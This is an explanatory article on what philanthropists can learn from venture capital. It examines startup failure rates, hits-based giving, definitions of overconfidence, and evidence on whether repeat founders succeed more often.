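# Venture capital lessons for philanthropy: do overconfidence and repeat founding predict success?

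## How venture investing works and why donors borrow from it

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for part ownership. The companies pay no interest, and investors get their money back only through an exit, which is when someone buys the company or it lists its shares on a stock market. US venture investors put $320 billion into 15,352 deals in 2025, according to the NVCA (2026), the industry's trade association.

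Some philanthropists model their giving on venture investing. They fund projects that will probably fail, back bold founders, and prefer people who have built something before. Each habit rests on a belief about what success looks like or who achieves it, and researchers can test those beliefs.

### Inside a venture fund

Venture fund managers raise money from pension funds, university endowments and rich families, who usually commit it for about ten years. The managers spread it over many companies because they can't tell at the start which ones will grow. Suppose they raise $100 million (ignoring fees). They first invest $2 million in each of 25 companies and keep the other $50 million in reserve.

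Each $2 million buys, say, a fifth of a company. A year or two later the company needs more money and sells new shares, which shrinks the fund's portion unless the managers buy some of them. These later purchases are called follow-on rounds. By then the managers have seen a product and know whether it has customers, so they can put the reserve into the companies that are doing well and stop funding the others. Staged funding means paying in instalments and deciding on each one after seeing the results of the last.

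Suppose one of the 25 companies does very well. The managers invest another $8 million in it over several rounds and end up with 12% of the shares, and the company goes public at a value of $2 billion. Their stake is worth $240 million on a total investment of $10 million, a return multiple of 24. The other 24 companies received $90 million and returned $60 million. The whole fund has tripled its money, but it would have lost a third without that one company.

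The sum works because the fund can lose only what it paid for a stake, while its possible gain has no limit. When a few very large outcomes make up most of the total, statisticians call the distribution heavy-tailed. Y Combinator, a programme that funds startups in batches, had results like this. Its co-founder Paul Graham wrote in *Black Swan Farming* (2012) that the companies it had backed were worth around $10 billion in total, and that Dropbox and Airbnb accounted for about three quarters of that.

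Graham concluded that an investor in this position should care little about a company's chance of succeeding and a great deal about its chance of succeeding enormously, which matters for everything donors have borrowed since. A higher chance of one doesn't always mean a higher chance of the other. A sensible team with a sensible plan may build a modest business that makes no difference to the fund. A pair of 19-year-olds with no settled plan will probably fail, yet may have a better chance of a giant success. If the big winners return 10,000 times the investment, an investor could back a thousand failures of the same size for each winner and still get back about ten times the total invested.

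Because plans change, investors look closely at the people running a company. Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and Strebulaev surveyed 885 venture capitalists in 2016, and 95% named the management team as an important factor in choosing investments. One of the four researchers reported this finding in VentureBeat's *Jockeys trump horses in race to secure VC funding*.

### The case for hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky applied this reasoning to charity in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He proposed that philanthropy may be a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures, and said the organisation was open to work with a more than 90% chance of failing.

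The argument starts from expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In one example, a $1 million grant will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while another grant of the same size has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky counts the grants as equally good because 10% of 5,000 is 500. This reasoning doesn't favour risk for its own sake, and the result depends heavily on the small probability. If the true chance is 5%, the risky grant is worth half as much as the safe one, and a donor would find it very hard to tell 5% from 10% in advance.

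Karnofsky's first reason to expect the risky grants to come out ahead is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. A portfolio with one such success and many failures would still have done very well. Karnofsky concedes that a list of successes leaves out the failures, but answers that the examples come from a fairly small pool of prominent philanthropists. That helps a little, but it doesn't give the number of failed bets per success, which is needed to work out what the strategy returned.

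Donors also have more freedom than other funders. They don't need to make a profit or persuade voters, so they can support ideas that are unproven, unpopular or decades from producing results. The remaining argument is the analogy with venture capital. Both kinds of funder divide a fixed sum among projects with widely varying outcomes, and a donor who needs no financial return can bear failure more easily than an investor can. Donors could therefore sustain a hits-based strategy, but the analogy doesn't establish whether the results of giving are as lopsided as the results of startups.

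This approach abandons much of ordinary good practice. Karnofsky would not require strong evidence before a grant, defer to experts or seek consensus, because the best opportunities may be the ones that others have overlooked. Staff must instead exercise demanding judgement. They should know a field deeply, consider how much good a project could do at best and how much damage at worst, and then support strong leaders with few conditions. Karnofsky admits that the funder will often look overconfident and underinformed, and sometimes will be, but distinguishes this from arrogance. Funders can support an unpopular idea while stating their doubts, studying the objections and keeping to common-sense ethics.

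Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the example of the two grants and the comparison with venture capital, but its tone is more cautious. The organisation now expects some grants to have no impact, many to perform about as well as predicted, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. It suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to favour safer grants even when a risky one looks better on paper. Staff forecast the odds of success and track how accurate the forecasts are. They also look for people with strong track records, reasoning that "past performance predicts future results".

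An older movement, venture philanthropy, also borrowed from venture capitalists, but it mostly took other practices. Moody (2006), in *The Construction and Evolution of Venture Philanthropy*, traces the term to 1969 and the boom to a 1997 *Harvard Business Review* article in which Letts, Ryan and Grossman urged foundations to learn from venture capitalists. New funds sprang up between 1998 and 2000. They offered charities several years of money, management advice and often a board member, and demanded measured results. New Profit, one of the best known, typically commits $1 million over four years, according to Inside Philanthropy's *“Build Capital.” Inside the World of Venture Philanthropy* (2018). Moody lists backing many ventures in the knowledge that most will fail among the practices that were hard to adapt. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Venture Capital and Philanthropy* (1999),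 Mark Kramer, an investor and foundation trustee, wrote that he could not imagine a foundation board pleased to see half its grants fail. Some funds closed after the technology crash, while others, including New Profit, kept growing, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Revolution Was Ventured, But What Did It Gain?* (2003). The movement was always small, accounting for less than 0.2% of US foundation giving in 2001. Inside Philanthropy's *Venture Philanthropy*, a guide for donors, does still include a taste for high risk, alongside board seats and planned exits.

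### Three beliefs to test

A donor who copies venture investors takes on some or all of these beliefs:

- Most ventures fail, and a few pay for all the rest.
- Overconfident founders do better.
- People who have founded before do better.

Karnofsky and Graham both state the belief about failure outright, but the belief about overconfidence is more of a hunch. Karnofsky defends a funder who looks overconfident but never asks for overconfident grantees. Graham observes that the most successful founders tend to pursue ideas that almost nobody else thinks are good, which could easily lead people to favor founders who ignore the odds. Psychologists have offered a possible reason to favor them, which is that overconfidence can raise ambition, resolve and persistence. Coefficient Giving's preference for strong track records is close to the belief about repeat founders but narrower, because "repeat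 founder" also includes people who tried before and didn't succeed.

"Do better" is also ambiguous, because a trait might lower a founder's chance of modest success but raise the chance of a huge one. Investors would benefit from that trade-off in a business where a few huge successes produce most of the returns, but a study that counted only how many firms survived would miss it.

### What overconfidence means

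Moore and Healy found in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that psychologists had used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. For example, a founder who makes water filters might forecast 10,000 sales in her first year and sell 6,000.

Her forecast was too high, which is an example of overestimation, or expecting better results than one gets. Suppose she also expected to outsell nine in ten of the startups that began alongside hers, but half of them outsold her. That is overplacement, or thinking that one ranks higher among others than one does. If she was also 90% sure that sales would fall between 9,000 and 11,000, a range that narrow suggests overprecision, or being too sure that one's estimates are accurate. One miss proves little, because even someone who judged her own uncertainty perfectly would miss one such range in ten. Researchers therefore ask each person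 for many ranges, and they find that people's 90% ranges typically contain the right answer less than half the time.

The errors can come apart. Had the same founder forecast 4,000 sales, "give or take a hundred", she would have underestimated her results and still been far too sure of them. Moore and Healy show that overestimation and overplacement even tend to pull in opposite directions. In their model, a person who has just taken a quiz guesses her score by averaging what she expected beforehand with her gut feeling about how it went:

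guess = α × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − α) × (gut feeling)

α lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the gut feeling is less reliable. She knows even less about how other people did, so her guess about them stays closer to what she originally expected. Suppose everyone expects 5 out of 10, but the quiz is so hard that everyone gets 2. She might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others. She would then be overestimating her score but ranking herself too low. On an easy quiz, she would underestimate her score and rank herself too high.

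Starting a company is hard, so a founder could easily overestimate her own sales while believing that her rivals will sell more. A study of overestimation (expecting to do better than one does) therefore can't replace a study of overplacement (overrating oneself relative to others), or vice versa. Moore and Healy estimated that about 64% of the empirical studies on overconfidence dealt with overestimation and only 5% with overplacement.

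Optimism, unlike overconfidence, is a general expectation that things will turn out well, whatever one's own part in them. The filter maker may forecast 10,000 sales because she overrates her skill at selling, or because she assumes that the economy and the weather will be favorable and her suppliers reliable. Bernoster, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence, Optimism and Entrepreneurship*, measured the two separately. For optimism, they asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best". For overprecision, they asked for 90% ranges on ten facts, including the length of the Nile and the diameter of the moon. One miss in ten would be expected by chance, so they counted only the misses beyond that. Many other studies measure overconfidence by a founder's faith in the venture, which may be plain optimism.

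### Selection and learning by doing

Suppose a researcher finds that first ventures succeed 18% of the time and second ventures 30%. Founders may have learned how to found by doing it, but the same figures can arise when nobody has learned anything.

Imagine 100 first-time founders. Twenty are gifted and succeed half the time, and the other 80 succeed one time in ten, so 18 of the 100 succeed. All 20 gifted founders then start a second company, but only 20 of the others do. This time the gifted founders have 10 successes and the others have 2, so the success rate rises from 18% to 30%. The rise is due to selection, which means the two groups differ because of who entered them. Suppose instead that all 100 founders start again and experience raises everyone's chance of success by 12 percentage points. The rate again rises to 30%, but the cause is learning by doing.

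A donor who only wants to choose founders likely to succeed can use the figure whether or not founders learn by doing, provided that a similar process sorts founders in the donor's own field. Paying for newcomers' first projects to make their second ones better works only if founders do learn by doing.

It is also unclear whether overconfident people choose to found companies or whether the pressure and uncertainty of running one make people overconfident. To rule out the effect of running a company, Bernoster and colleagues tested 173 students who had yet to choose a main occupation. They found that overprecision was associated with intending to start a firm. This fits the first explanation, though students who intend to start a firm may never do so.

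### What each kind of evidence can show

Investment records list what investors paid and what they got back, so they can show how unevenly success is distributed. But they cover only the companies that investors chose, and a company without an exit has no final result. The NVCA reports that of 859 US private companies with paper values above $1 billion, only 30 to 40 had an exit in 2025. PitchBook (2026), a data firm, found that the gap between paper value and money realised was still widening in mid-2026.

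Researchers can use business registries to follow one person from firm to firm, but registries include ordinary firms that no venture investor would fund, and they don't record what founders believed. Surveys record founders' beliefs, but a founder who answers after starting a company may report confidence that the experience has changed. Recordings of pitches show what investors responded to and, once the companies' results are known, whether those things predicted success.

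Experiments are the cleanest way to find a cause, because the experimenter can change one thing at random and see what follows. But they are less realistic, since the subjects are often students playing for small sums. Formal models show what must be true if their assumptions hold, such as how many failures a portfolio can withstand, but they don't test those assumptions. The results of grants come closest to the donor's own situation, but they have no market price, and the person who judges whether a grant succeeded is often the one who made it.

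## Investment records: how often startups fail

"Nine out of ten startups fail" is one of the most repeated figures about startups, but its origin is unclear. Hallgren (2024), in *Let's Talk About That 90% Startup Failure Rate*, traced it as far as Failory, a website about failed startups, which credited a 2019 report by the research firm Startup Genome. Failory also calls the figure's exact accuracy "beside the point for most people". Nanoglobals' *Is It True That 90% of Startups Fail?* cites the same report, in which one entrepreneur in twelve succeeds. But the figure is older than the report, since Griffith (2017), in *Conventional Wisdom Says 90% of Startups Fail. Data Says Otherwise*, had already heard it dozens of times.

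A related claim, that eight in ten businesses fail within 18 months, has a similar history. Tech.co's *The ‘8 out of 10 Startups Fail’ Statistic Is a Myth* (2016) traced it to a 2013 Forbes article that credited Bloomberg, but could not find the Bloomberg source.

"Nine in ten" is still defensible under some definitions of failure. Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard Business School has given three rates for startups, which *Fail Fast, Fail Often, Fail Everywhere* (pbokelly, 2015) quotes from The New Yorker. Investors lose everything in 30–40% of cases, the company misses the projected return on investment in 70–80%, and it falls short of a declared projection in 90–95%. For the same companies, the failure rate more than doubles from the first definition to the last. People also seem to have changed the meaning of the middle figure as they repeated it. Failory, citing Ghosh's data on about 2,000 venture-backed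 companies, gives 75% as the share that never return cash to investors, which is much worse than missing a target.

### All new businesses

About half of new US businesses of every kind are still open after five years. The US Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) puts average survival for 1994–2022 at 67.7% after two years, 49.2% after five, 33.9% after ten and 25.5% after fifteen. Businesses are less likely to close as they age, and 69.5% of those that reach their fifth year also reach their tenth. About 13% are left after thirty years, according to Sherwood News (2025), so the claim that "nine in ten fail" is roughly true of ordinary businesses over that period.

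Recent cohorts of new businesses have survived at similar rates to earlier ones. *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (Fairlie, 2026) found that 77.9% of new businesses survived their first year in 2025, compared with 79.4% in 2019 and 75.2% in 2009, during the Great Recession. Axios (2025) reported that 51.6% of businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open five years later, despite the pandemic. Interest rates and prices rose quickly just after the 2022 cohort opened, and an above-average share of those businesses closed within three years, according to Axios (2026).

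These figures count establishments, which are individual places of business with paid employees. A new branch of an old chain therefore counts as a new business, although Fairlie notes that establishments and firms have historically survived at very similar rates. The figures exclude businesses with no employees, which make up 82% of US small businesses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which supplies the survival data, counts about 1.6 million more establishments than the Census Bureau, partly because it includes many more employers that provide care to elderly and disabled people, according to *New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026).

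A business can also close without failing, for example because its owner retires, sells it or moves it. About 1.2 million US establishments closed in 2024, but businesses filed only about 24,000 bankruptcies, according to Founder Reports' *Business Failure Statistics*. Conversely, a company can stay open for years without ever repaying its investors, so survival rates are of little use to a venture investor.

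### What investors got back

Venture investors usually count an investment as a failure if it pays back less than they put in. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) looked at US startups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009, and compared what investors got from each company at exit or bankruptcy with everything they had put in. About 55% of the companies ended at a loss. The 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the money that came back.

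Google was one of the extreme cases. The venture firm Sequoia paid $12.5 million for its stake in 1999, and by 2005 the stake was worth over $4 billion, about 320 times as much. Other investors had turned Google down.

Kerr and colleagues had to estimate part of the total because their database lacked a final value for many companies. Some had gone bankrupt or been sold at an unreported price, and others were still listed as private years after their last funding. The researchers suspected that most of the sales at unreported prices were fire sales and that companies with no new funding for three years were probably bankrupt. To be cautious, they assumed that investors got back 1.5 times their money from those sales and a quarter of it from the companies without new funding. Counting probable fire sales as modest gains lowers the estimated failure rate, so the true rate was probably above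 55%. The researchers report that their results hold for a wide range of other values, including an average of twice the investment, which they consider implausible.

For comparison, Kerr and colleagues cite William Sahlman's 2010 figures from eleven early-stage venture firms, which lost money on 64% of their investments. The 8% of investments that returned more than five times the money put in produced about 60% of the gross return. They don't say how Sahlman valued missing exits. The sample is also small, and firms that share their results may have better ones than firms that don't. Kerr and colleagues obtained the records of another firm, a large and successful one, which lost money on about 60% of its investments, regardless of the scores its partners initially gave them.

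Correlation Ventures, an investment firm that uses an algorithm to help choose companies, found a similar pattern in a much larger set of deals. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports the firm's results for more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. About 65% returned less than the investment, 10% returned at least five times the investment, and 4% returned at least ten times. Levine, also a venture investor, had been using a more optimistic rule of thumb, in which a third of companies fail, a third return the money and a third do well. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports Correlation's updated figures, in which almost two thirds of financings in the previous decade had lost money, despite a booming market.

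A financing is one round of investment, so a company that raises five rounds appears five times in these figures. Suppose investors in the first round pay $1 a share, investors in a later round pay $40, and the company then sells for $50 a share. For the same company, the first financing returns 50 times the money and the later one 1.25 times. Levine asked for results by company, but Correlation had not sorted them that way.

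Correlation also measured results by the amount invested and found that 51% of the capital lost money and less than 4% returned ten times or more, according to a passage quoted in Wccftech's *VCs Lose a Lot of Money Hunting for the 10x Return*. The passage refers to companies "exiting over the last decade", so Correlation apparently left out those without an exit. This could bias the result either way, because the missing companies include dormant ones that will never repay anyone and strong ones whose owners are in no hurry to sell. Neither Levine nor the quoted passage explains how Correlation treated exits at undisclosed prices.

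The share of money lost can be much lower than the share of companies that fail, because investors can stop funding a weak company early. In AVC's *Losing Money*, the investor Fred Wilson describes putting $50 million of a fund's $120 million into nine companies that lost money. He expected about 40% of the next fund's companies to fail, but to account for only about $35 million of its $140 million.

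The failure rate also depends on how strictly failure is defined and how far along companies are when the count starts. Founder Collective's *Analyzing 13 Years of My Investing History* counts 19 write-offs among an early-stage investor's 75 investments, or about 25%, but an investment that paid back half its cost wouldn't normally count as a write-off. The rate is lower among companies that had already done well. According to Fortune (2021), the venture investor Ali Tamaseb found that about 17% of startups that had reached a value of $1 billion had since closed or fallen below that value. He expected that share to rise.

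### The best funds and their losing investments

The records so far pool the investments of many funds, but data from Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, also allow a comparison between funds. Horsley Bridge shared results for just over 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014 with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and three people there wrote about them. Evans's *In praise of failure* reports that about half of the investments returned less than they cost, while the 6% that returned at least ten times the money produced 60% of total returns. *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) adds that this 6% received only 4.5% of the money invested.

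Dixon ranked the funds from worst to best and plotted how often each group lost money. The curve was U-shaped. Bad funds lost money often, good funds less often, and great funds more often than good ones. Dixon compares the great funds to Babe Ruth, a baseball player who hit many home runs and struck out often.

The great funds also had larger successes. Evans looked at the investments that returned more than ten times their cost. These investments returned an average of 26.7 times their cost in funds that returned three to five times their money overall, and 64.3 times in funds that returned more than five times their money.

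The rise in losses among the top funds is the weaker of the two findings. In *Why startups are hard*, Chen interprets the same data as showing that funds returning more than five times their money lose money on investments about as often as those returning two to three times. On either interpretation, the best funds didn't achieve their returns by avoiding failures.

The top funds' successes are larger partly because the funds are sorted by their results. A fund that owns a company like Google will land in the top group because of that one company, even if its managers chose at random. Sorting therefore puts most of the enormous successes in the top group, and it can't show whether those managers were bolder or more skilful than the rest.

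Losing more often isn't a sign of a good fund either, since bad funds also lost more often. A donor who knew only that half of a funder's projects had failed couldn't tell whether the funder was good or bad, which is one reason not to treat a failure rate as a target.

There are also reasons to be careful with the data. They cover only funds that Horsley Bridge chose to invest in, so managers it rejected are missing. Horsley Bridge also invested in Andreessen Horowitz's own funds, and a venture firm has an interest in presenting failed investments as a necessary part of finding great ones. None of the three writers explains how Horsley Bridge valued companies that had not yet exited. This matters because Dixon published the first charts in June 2015, when many companies funded in 2013 or 2014 had probably not exited yet.

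### Good and bad years

Failure rates also depend heavily on when investors put their money in. Griffith's evidence against "nine in ten" came from Cambridge Associates, an investment firm that tracked 27,259 venture-backed startups between 1990 and 2010. It counted a company as a failure if its investors broke even or lost money. Even by this broad definition, the failure rate peaked at 79% in 2000, when the technology boom collapsed, and had not been above 60% since 2001. Griffith doesn't explain how the firm handled missing exits. A donor who used the twenty-year average would be combining very different markets, with failure rates that varied by about 20 percentage points.

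It is too early to judge the startups that raised money in the 2020s, because some funds from those years are still investing. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* found that funds from 2023 had 35% of their money left to spend, and funds from 2021 had 16%.

Early results would be misleading because failures tend to come before successes. Chen repeats the investors' saying that "lemons ripen early". A weak company may run out of money in two years, while a strong one may take ten to go public. Counting only the investments that had ended would therefore make a young group of companies look worse than it was, and counting all those still open as successes would make it look better than it was.

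### What the records leave out

Venture records cover only the companies that investors chose, about 0.05% of startups according to an estimate that Failory repeats. Investors have already rejected the plans they thought worst, and nobody knows how those would have done with the same money. A donor therefore can't simply use the venture success rate as a base rate (the share of a whole class of projects that succeeds) for people who arrive with an untested plan.

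The records also measure success from the investor's side. If investors put $20 million into a company and another firm buys it for $15 million, the sale counts as a loss, even if the founders earned good salaries for six years and the buyer keeps selling the product. Conversely, one huge winner can make a fund successful, but the founders of its failed companies gain nothing from that. Evans points out that founders can normally run only one company at a time and commit years of their lives to it.

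Return multiples also leave out a company's effects on people other than its investors, which are usually what a donor is paying for. A company might develop a cheap malaria test, fail to make a profit and sell its patents for almost nothing. Its investors would record a near-total loss, even if clinics kept using the test for decades.

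## Venture-backed founders who start again

Investors lose money on more than half of the companies they choose, so they would gain a lot from knowing which founders will do well. They can check whether a founder has succeeded before. In *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) tested how well past success predicts future success.

The researchers used VentureSource, a commercial database of companies that had raised venture capital, to follow 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies, all of which had raised their first venture money by 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by December 2007. They found 708 repeat founders, who accounted for 1,037 later ventures.

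The database omits companies that never raised venture capital, so some of the "first-time" founders had probably run a business before. The definition of success also excludes acquired companies, even those sold at a high price, although the researchers report similar results when they count sales above $50 million as successes.

### Experience or earlier success

Gompers and colleagues first compared all repeat founders with first-timers, adjusting for the company's industry, age, location and stage of development, the year, and its investors' experience. Repeat founders had a predicted success rate of 25.0%, compared with 20.9% for first-timers. This difference looks like the result of founders learning by doing.

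Repeat founders' advantage over first-time founders was largely limited to those whose earlier ventures had succeeded. Their predicted success rate was 30.3%. Founders who had failed before had a rate of 21.8%, less than one percentage point above first-time founders, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

Nearly all of the repeat founders' four-point advantage came from those who had succeeded the first time. They made up about 37% of repeat founders, and their success rate the next time was 30.3%. The rate for the other 63%, who had not succeeded before, was 21.8%. The weighted average is about 25%, the rate for repeat founders as a whole. Founders who had failed also had experience hiring staff, raising money and dealing with customers, but they did hardly any better than first-time founders.

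These figures count a company with three founders three times. When the researchers counted each company once, the predicted success rates were 30.7% if any founder had succeeded before, 21.3% if the team included a repeat founder but none had succeeded, and 17.1% if all the founders were new. This time experience alone had a small but statistically significant effect of about four percentage points. The effect fell to about one point and was no longer significant when they compared companies backed by the same investor. They also didn't adjust for the size of the founding team, and a larger team is more likely to include a repeat founder. Experience may still have a small benefit, but the benefit of earlier success is larger and appears in every version of the analysis.

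People often quote lower figures for the other two groups, 18% for first-timers and 20% for founders who had failed. These come from the introduction to a 2008 working paper by Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, also called *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship*. Lerner, one of the four researchers, repeats them in a summary, *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*. They match the working paper's estimates for companies with the same investor, 17.7% and 19.8%. Its estimates for individual founders were already 20.9% and 22.1%, and the published introduction gives 21% and 22%. The choice matters because 30% is about 1.67 times 18% but only about 1.43 times 21%.

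### Who gets to start again

In the unadjusted figures, repeat founders succeeded 36.7% of the time in their first ventures, compared with 24.3% for people who founded only one company. This gap reflects selection, since repeat founders had no more experience at that point than anyone else in the database.

The repeat founders succeeded in 29.1% of their later ventures, compared with 25.3% for all first ventures. Experience may not explain the difference, because the same founders had a higher success rate on their first ventures than on their later ones.

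That drop doesn't mean experience made them worse. Success makes it easier to raise money again, so the founders who return include many whose first company was lucky, and that luck doesn't make their next company more likely to succeed. Their later companies were also younger when they first raised venture money, averaging 20 months old compared with 40 for their first companies, so they had more growing left to do.

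Gompers and colleagues' totals imply that about 12% of founders whose first company succeeded came back with another venture-backed one, compared with about 7% of those whose first company failed. Investors had presumably turned away many of the weakest failed founders, and the researchers suspect this is why those who returned did as well as first-time founders rather than worse. The 21.8% success rate therefore applies to founders whom investors chose to back again after a failure. A donor who funded every applicant with a failed project should expect a lower rate.

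The same screening makes it hard to rule out learning. Founders who failed may have started out less able than the average newcomer and then caught up, or investors may have picked the best of them. Either would produce similar success rates. Some of the most successful founders are probably missing too, since they may be too rich or too busy to start another company.

A failure is also weaker evidence of a founder's skill than a success is. Zunino, Dushnitsky and van Praag, in *How Do Investors Evaluate Past Entrepreneurial Failure*, argue that success takes both skill and luck, so founders can fail for lack of either. Suppose 40 of 100 founders are skilled and half of those are lucky. All 20 who succeed are skilled, but so are 20 of the 80 who fail. Someone who knows only that a founder failed should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the founder is skilled from 40% to 25%.

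### Timing, management and reputation

Some founders might succeed repeatedly because they are good at choosing when to start a company or because they are good at running one. To separate the two, Gompers and colleagues calculated the success rate of companies by industry and founding year, excluding the repeat founders' own companies. Of the computer startups founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985.

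They then used these rates, along with some facts about the company, to predict whether each repeat founder's first venture would succeed. They treated the prediction as a measure of "market timing" and the difference between it and the actual result as "managerial skill". By these measures, someone who succeeded with a computer company from 1985 had poor timing but managed very well, while someone who failed with one from 1983 had excellent timing but managed badly. The difference also includes luck and the quality of the idea, so "managerial skill" is a generous label for it.

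Founders who scored higher on timing or management were more likely to succeed in their second venture. The expected success rate was 30.5% for founders at the 75th percentile for timing and 23.7% for those at the 25th. For management, the rates were 30.5% and 23.4%.

If good timing were only luck, founders who had it once would be no more likely to have it again. Gompers and colleagues found that founders who had started in a good industry and year tended to do so again, even after adjusting for differences between industries. They concluded that timing is a skill, but the evidence for this is weak. The pattern weakened when they adjusted for the year and was no longer statistically significant when they adjusted for both industry and year. They took this to mean that the good timing was concentrated in a few booms, mainly in internet and biotechnology companies. About 61% of second ventures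 were in the same industry as the first, so some founders may simply have been working in the right field when a boom arrived.

The researchers also found that founders who timed their first venture well outperformed companies from the same industry and year in their second. Founders who managed their first venture well did not time their second any better. If the same people simply had both skills, good management in the first venture should also have predicted good timing in the second.

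Gompers and colleagues suggest reputation explains the mismatch. A hospital may hesitate to buy software from a new company that could close within a year, and the company may then close for lack of customers. Engineers and suppliers face the same problem. A founder with a famous success can persuade them to commit, which makes the new company more likely to succeed. This could happen even if the first success was pure luck, though the researchers think skill and reputation both play a part.

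Their evidence for reputation is indirect. They measured timing from the results of many companies but management from the result of only one. The management measure is therefore much noisier, so they could have missed a real link between good management and later timing.

They found less support for two other explanations. One is that successful founders do better because they are rich. Rich founders would be expected to use their own money first and turn to investors later, but successful founders raised venture capital earlier than first-timers. The other is that investors know more about founders who have succeeded and pick only the best of them. But the advantage of earlier success held for founders who started again within three years, before investors had much time to learn about them, and it was no larger when an investor from the earlier company invested again.

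The difference between skill and reputation matters to donors because reputation may not carry over to a new field. The founder of a successful payroll software company may find it easy to hire engineers for a health charity, but village clinics that have never heard of the company have no reason to trust its founder more than anyone else.

### Experienced investors and unproven founders

Companies with more experienced investors were generally more likely to succeed, but the difference depended on the founder's record. The table gives predicted success rates from Gompers and colleagues' company-level analysis. Its two columns show the rates for companies whose investors were at the 25th and 75th percentiles of experience, measured by how many companies they had already backed.

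| Founder's record | Less experienced investor | More experienced investor |
|---|---|---|
| First venture | 14.3% | 20.9% |
| Earlier failure | 17.7% | 25.9% |
| Earlier success | 31.6% | 32.2% |

Having an experienced investor was associated with a success rate about seven percentage points higher for first-time founders and eight points higher for founders who had failed before, but less than one point higher for founders who had already succeeded. Experienced investors may be better at spotting talent that isn't yet obvious, or they may give useful advice and introductions that proven founders don't need. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

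Under either explanation, a funder's own ability matters most with people who have not yet succeeded. A donor who knows a field well can add the most by backing newcomers. One who doesn't could rely more on track records, at least in fields where past success predicts future success.

### What a track record is worth to a funder

If successes are equally large, a donor can justify paying at most about 45% more for a project whose founder has already succeeded, because the ratio of the success rates (30.3 to 20.9) is about 1.45.

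Suppose a donor gives $1 million to each of 100 first-time founders. About 21 succeed, at a cost of roughly $4.8 million per success. Among 100 founders who have succeeded before, about 30 succeed again, so the donor could give each of them up to $1.45 million without paying more per success. By the same reasoning, founders who have failed before would justify grants only about 4% larger than those for first-time founders.

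The company-level rates give a higher limit, about 80% more per project (30.7 / 17.1 ≈ 1.8). These rates may suit a donor who funds teams, but the problem with team size still applies. Both limits assume that the whole advantage carries over to charitable work. If part of it comes from a reputation among software engineers and investors, the donor should pay less.

The sum also depends on the successes being equally large, and Gompers and colleagues didn't measure their size. A company that barely went public counts the same as one that became worth billions. A few enormous successes produce most venture returns, so a small difference in the chance of one could matter more than the nine-point gap in the chance of going public. These rates don't show whether proven founders have a better chance of an enormous success.

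Seven in ten founders with an earlier success did not succeed again. First-time founders produced most of the successes because there were so many of them. Counting by founder, first ventures accounted for about 88% of the successes in the database. An investor who refused to back first-time founders would have had a better success rate but would have missed most of the companies that went public.

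Venture investors don't seem to have paid extra for founders with a good record. Gompers and colleagues found that companies whose founders had succeeded before raised money at about the same valuations as similar companies. It is unclear why these founders didn't ask for more, although they may have negotiated for other terms.

### How investors treat a second attempt

A later study of deal terms, *Success is good but failure is not so bad either* (Nahata, 2019), found instead that repeat founders gave up less of their company and kept more control of its board than first-time founders did. Founders who had succeeded before got the best terms, and only they got higher valuations. But even those who had failed got better terms than first-time founders.

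Nahata sees this as a sign that founders learn from experience. It is stronger evidence that investors believe they do, since deal terms reflect what investors expect. Nahata also found that repeat founders' startups performed worse. This finding suggests that the investors' confidence was partly misplaced, and it is hard to reconcile with Gompers and colleagues' results.

More recent data suggest that the chance to start again depends on more than ability. Hebert, Tookes and Yimfor (2024), in *Financing The Next VC-Backed Startup*, studied founders of US companies that had raised venture capital between 2010 and 2022. Only 7.7% of those whose company failed raised venture money for another within five years, compared with 14.1% of those whose company had gone public or been bought. As in the older data, successful founders were nearly twice as likely to return.

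Hebert and colleagues then compared women and men who had founded the same startup. This removes differences in the quality of their previous company, which is the main thing a new investor can see. After adjusting for who had been chief executive and who had founded a company before, women were 28.1% less likely than their male co-founders to get venture money for their next startup. In the unadjusted figures, 7.8% of women who had succeeded raised money again, slightly below the 8.2% of men who had failed.

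Women were also less likely to start another business of any kind, so investors don't account for the whole gap. But among founders who did start one, women were 30% less likely to raise venture money after a failure and 18% less likely after a success. The researchers found no difference in how often women's and men's next startups succeeded, even though the women had raised less, but this comparison covered only 588 founders, too few to rule out a modest difference. In a later version, also titled *Financing the Next VC-Backed Startup*, Hebert, Yimfor and Tookes (2025) report that investors rewarded men for having founded a company before, whether or not it had succeeded. Investors gave women smaller deals after a failure and no larger ones after a success.

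A preference for repeat founders can reproduce the choices of earlier funders. Women made up 16% of founders with one venture-backed company, 9% of those with two and 4% of those with three or more. A donor who required applicants to have already founded a venture-backed company would exclude women more often than men, though this study provides no evidence that the women were less able.

Hebert and colleagues also report that success rises steeply with the number of companies founded. Among men, 17% of those with one startup had a success within five years, compared with 35% of those with two and nearly half of those with three or more. But founders with more startups have had more chances to succeed. If each startup had a 17% chance, about 31% of men with two startups and about 43% of those with three would succeed at least once. If a founder counts as successful once any startup succeeds,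 as appears to be the case, extra attempts could explain most of the rise among men. They would explain less of the rise among women, whose success rate was 12% with one startup and 32% with two, when extra attempts alone would predict about 23%.

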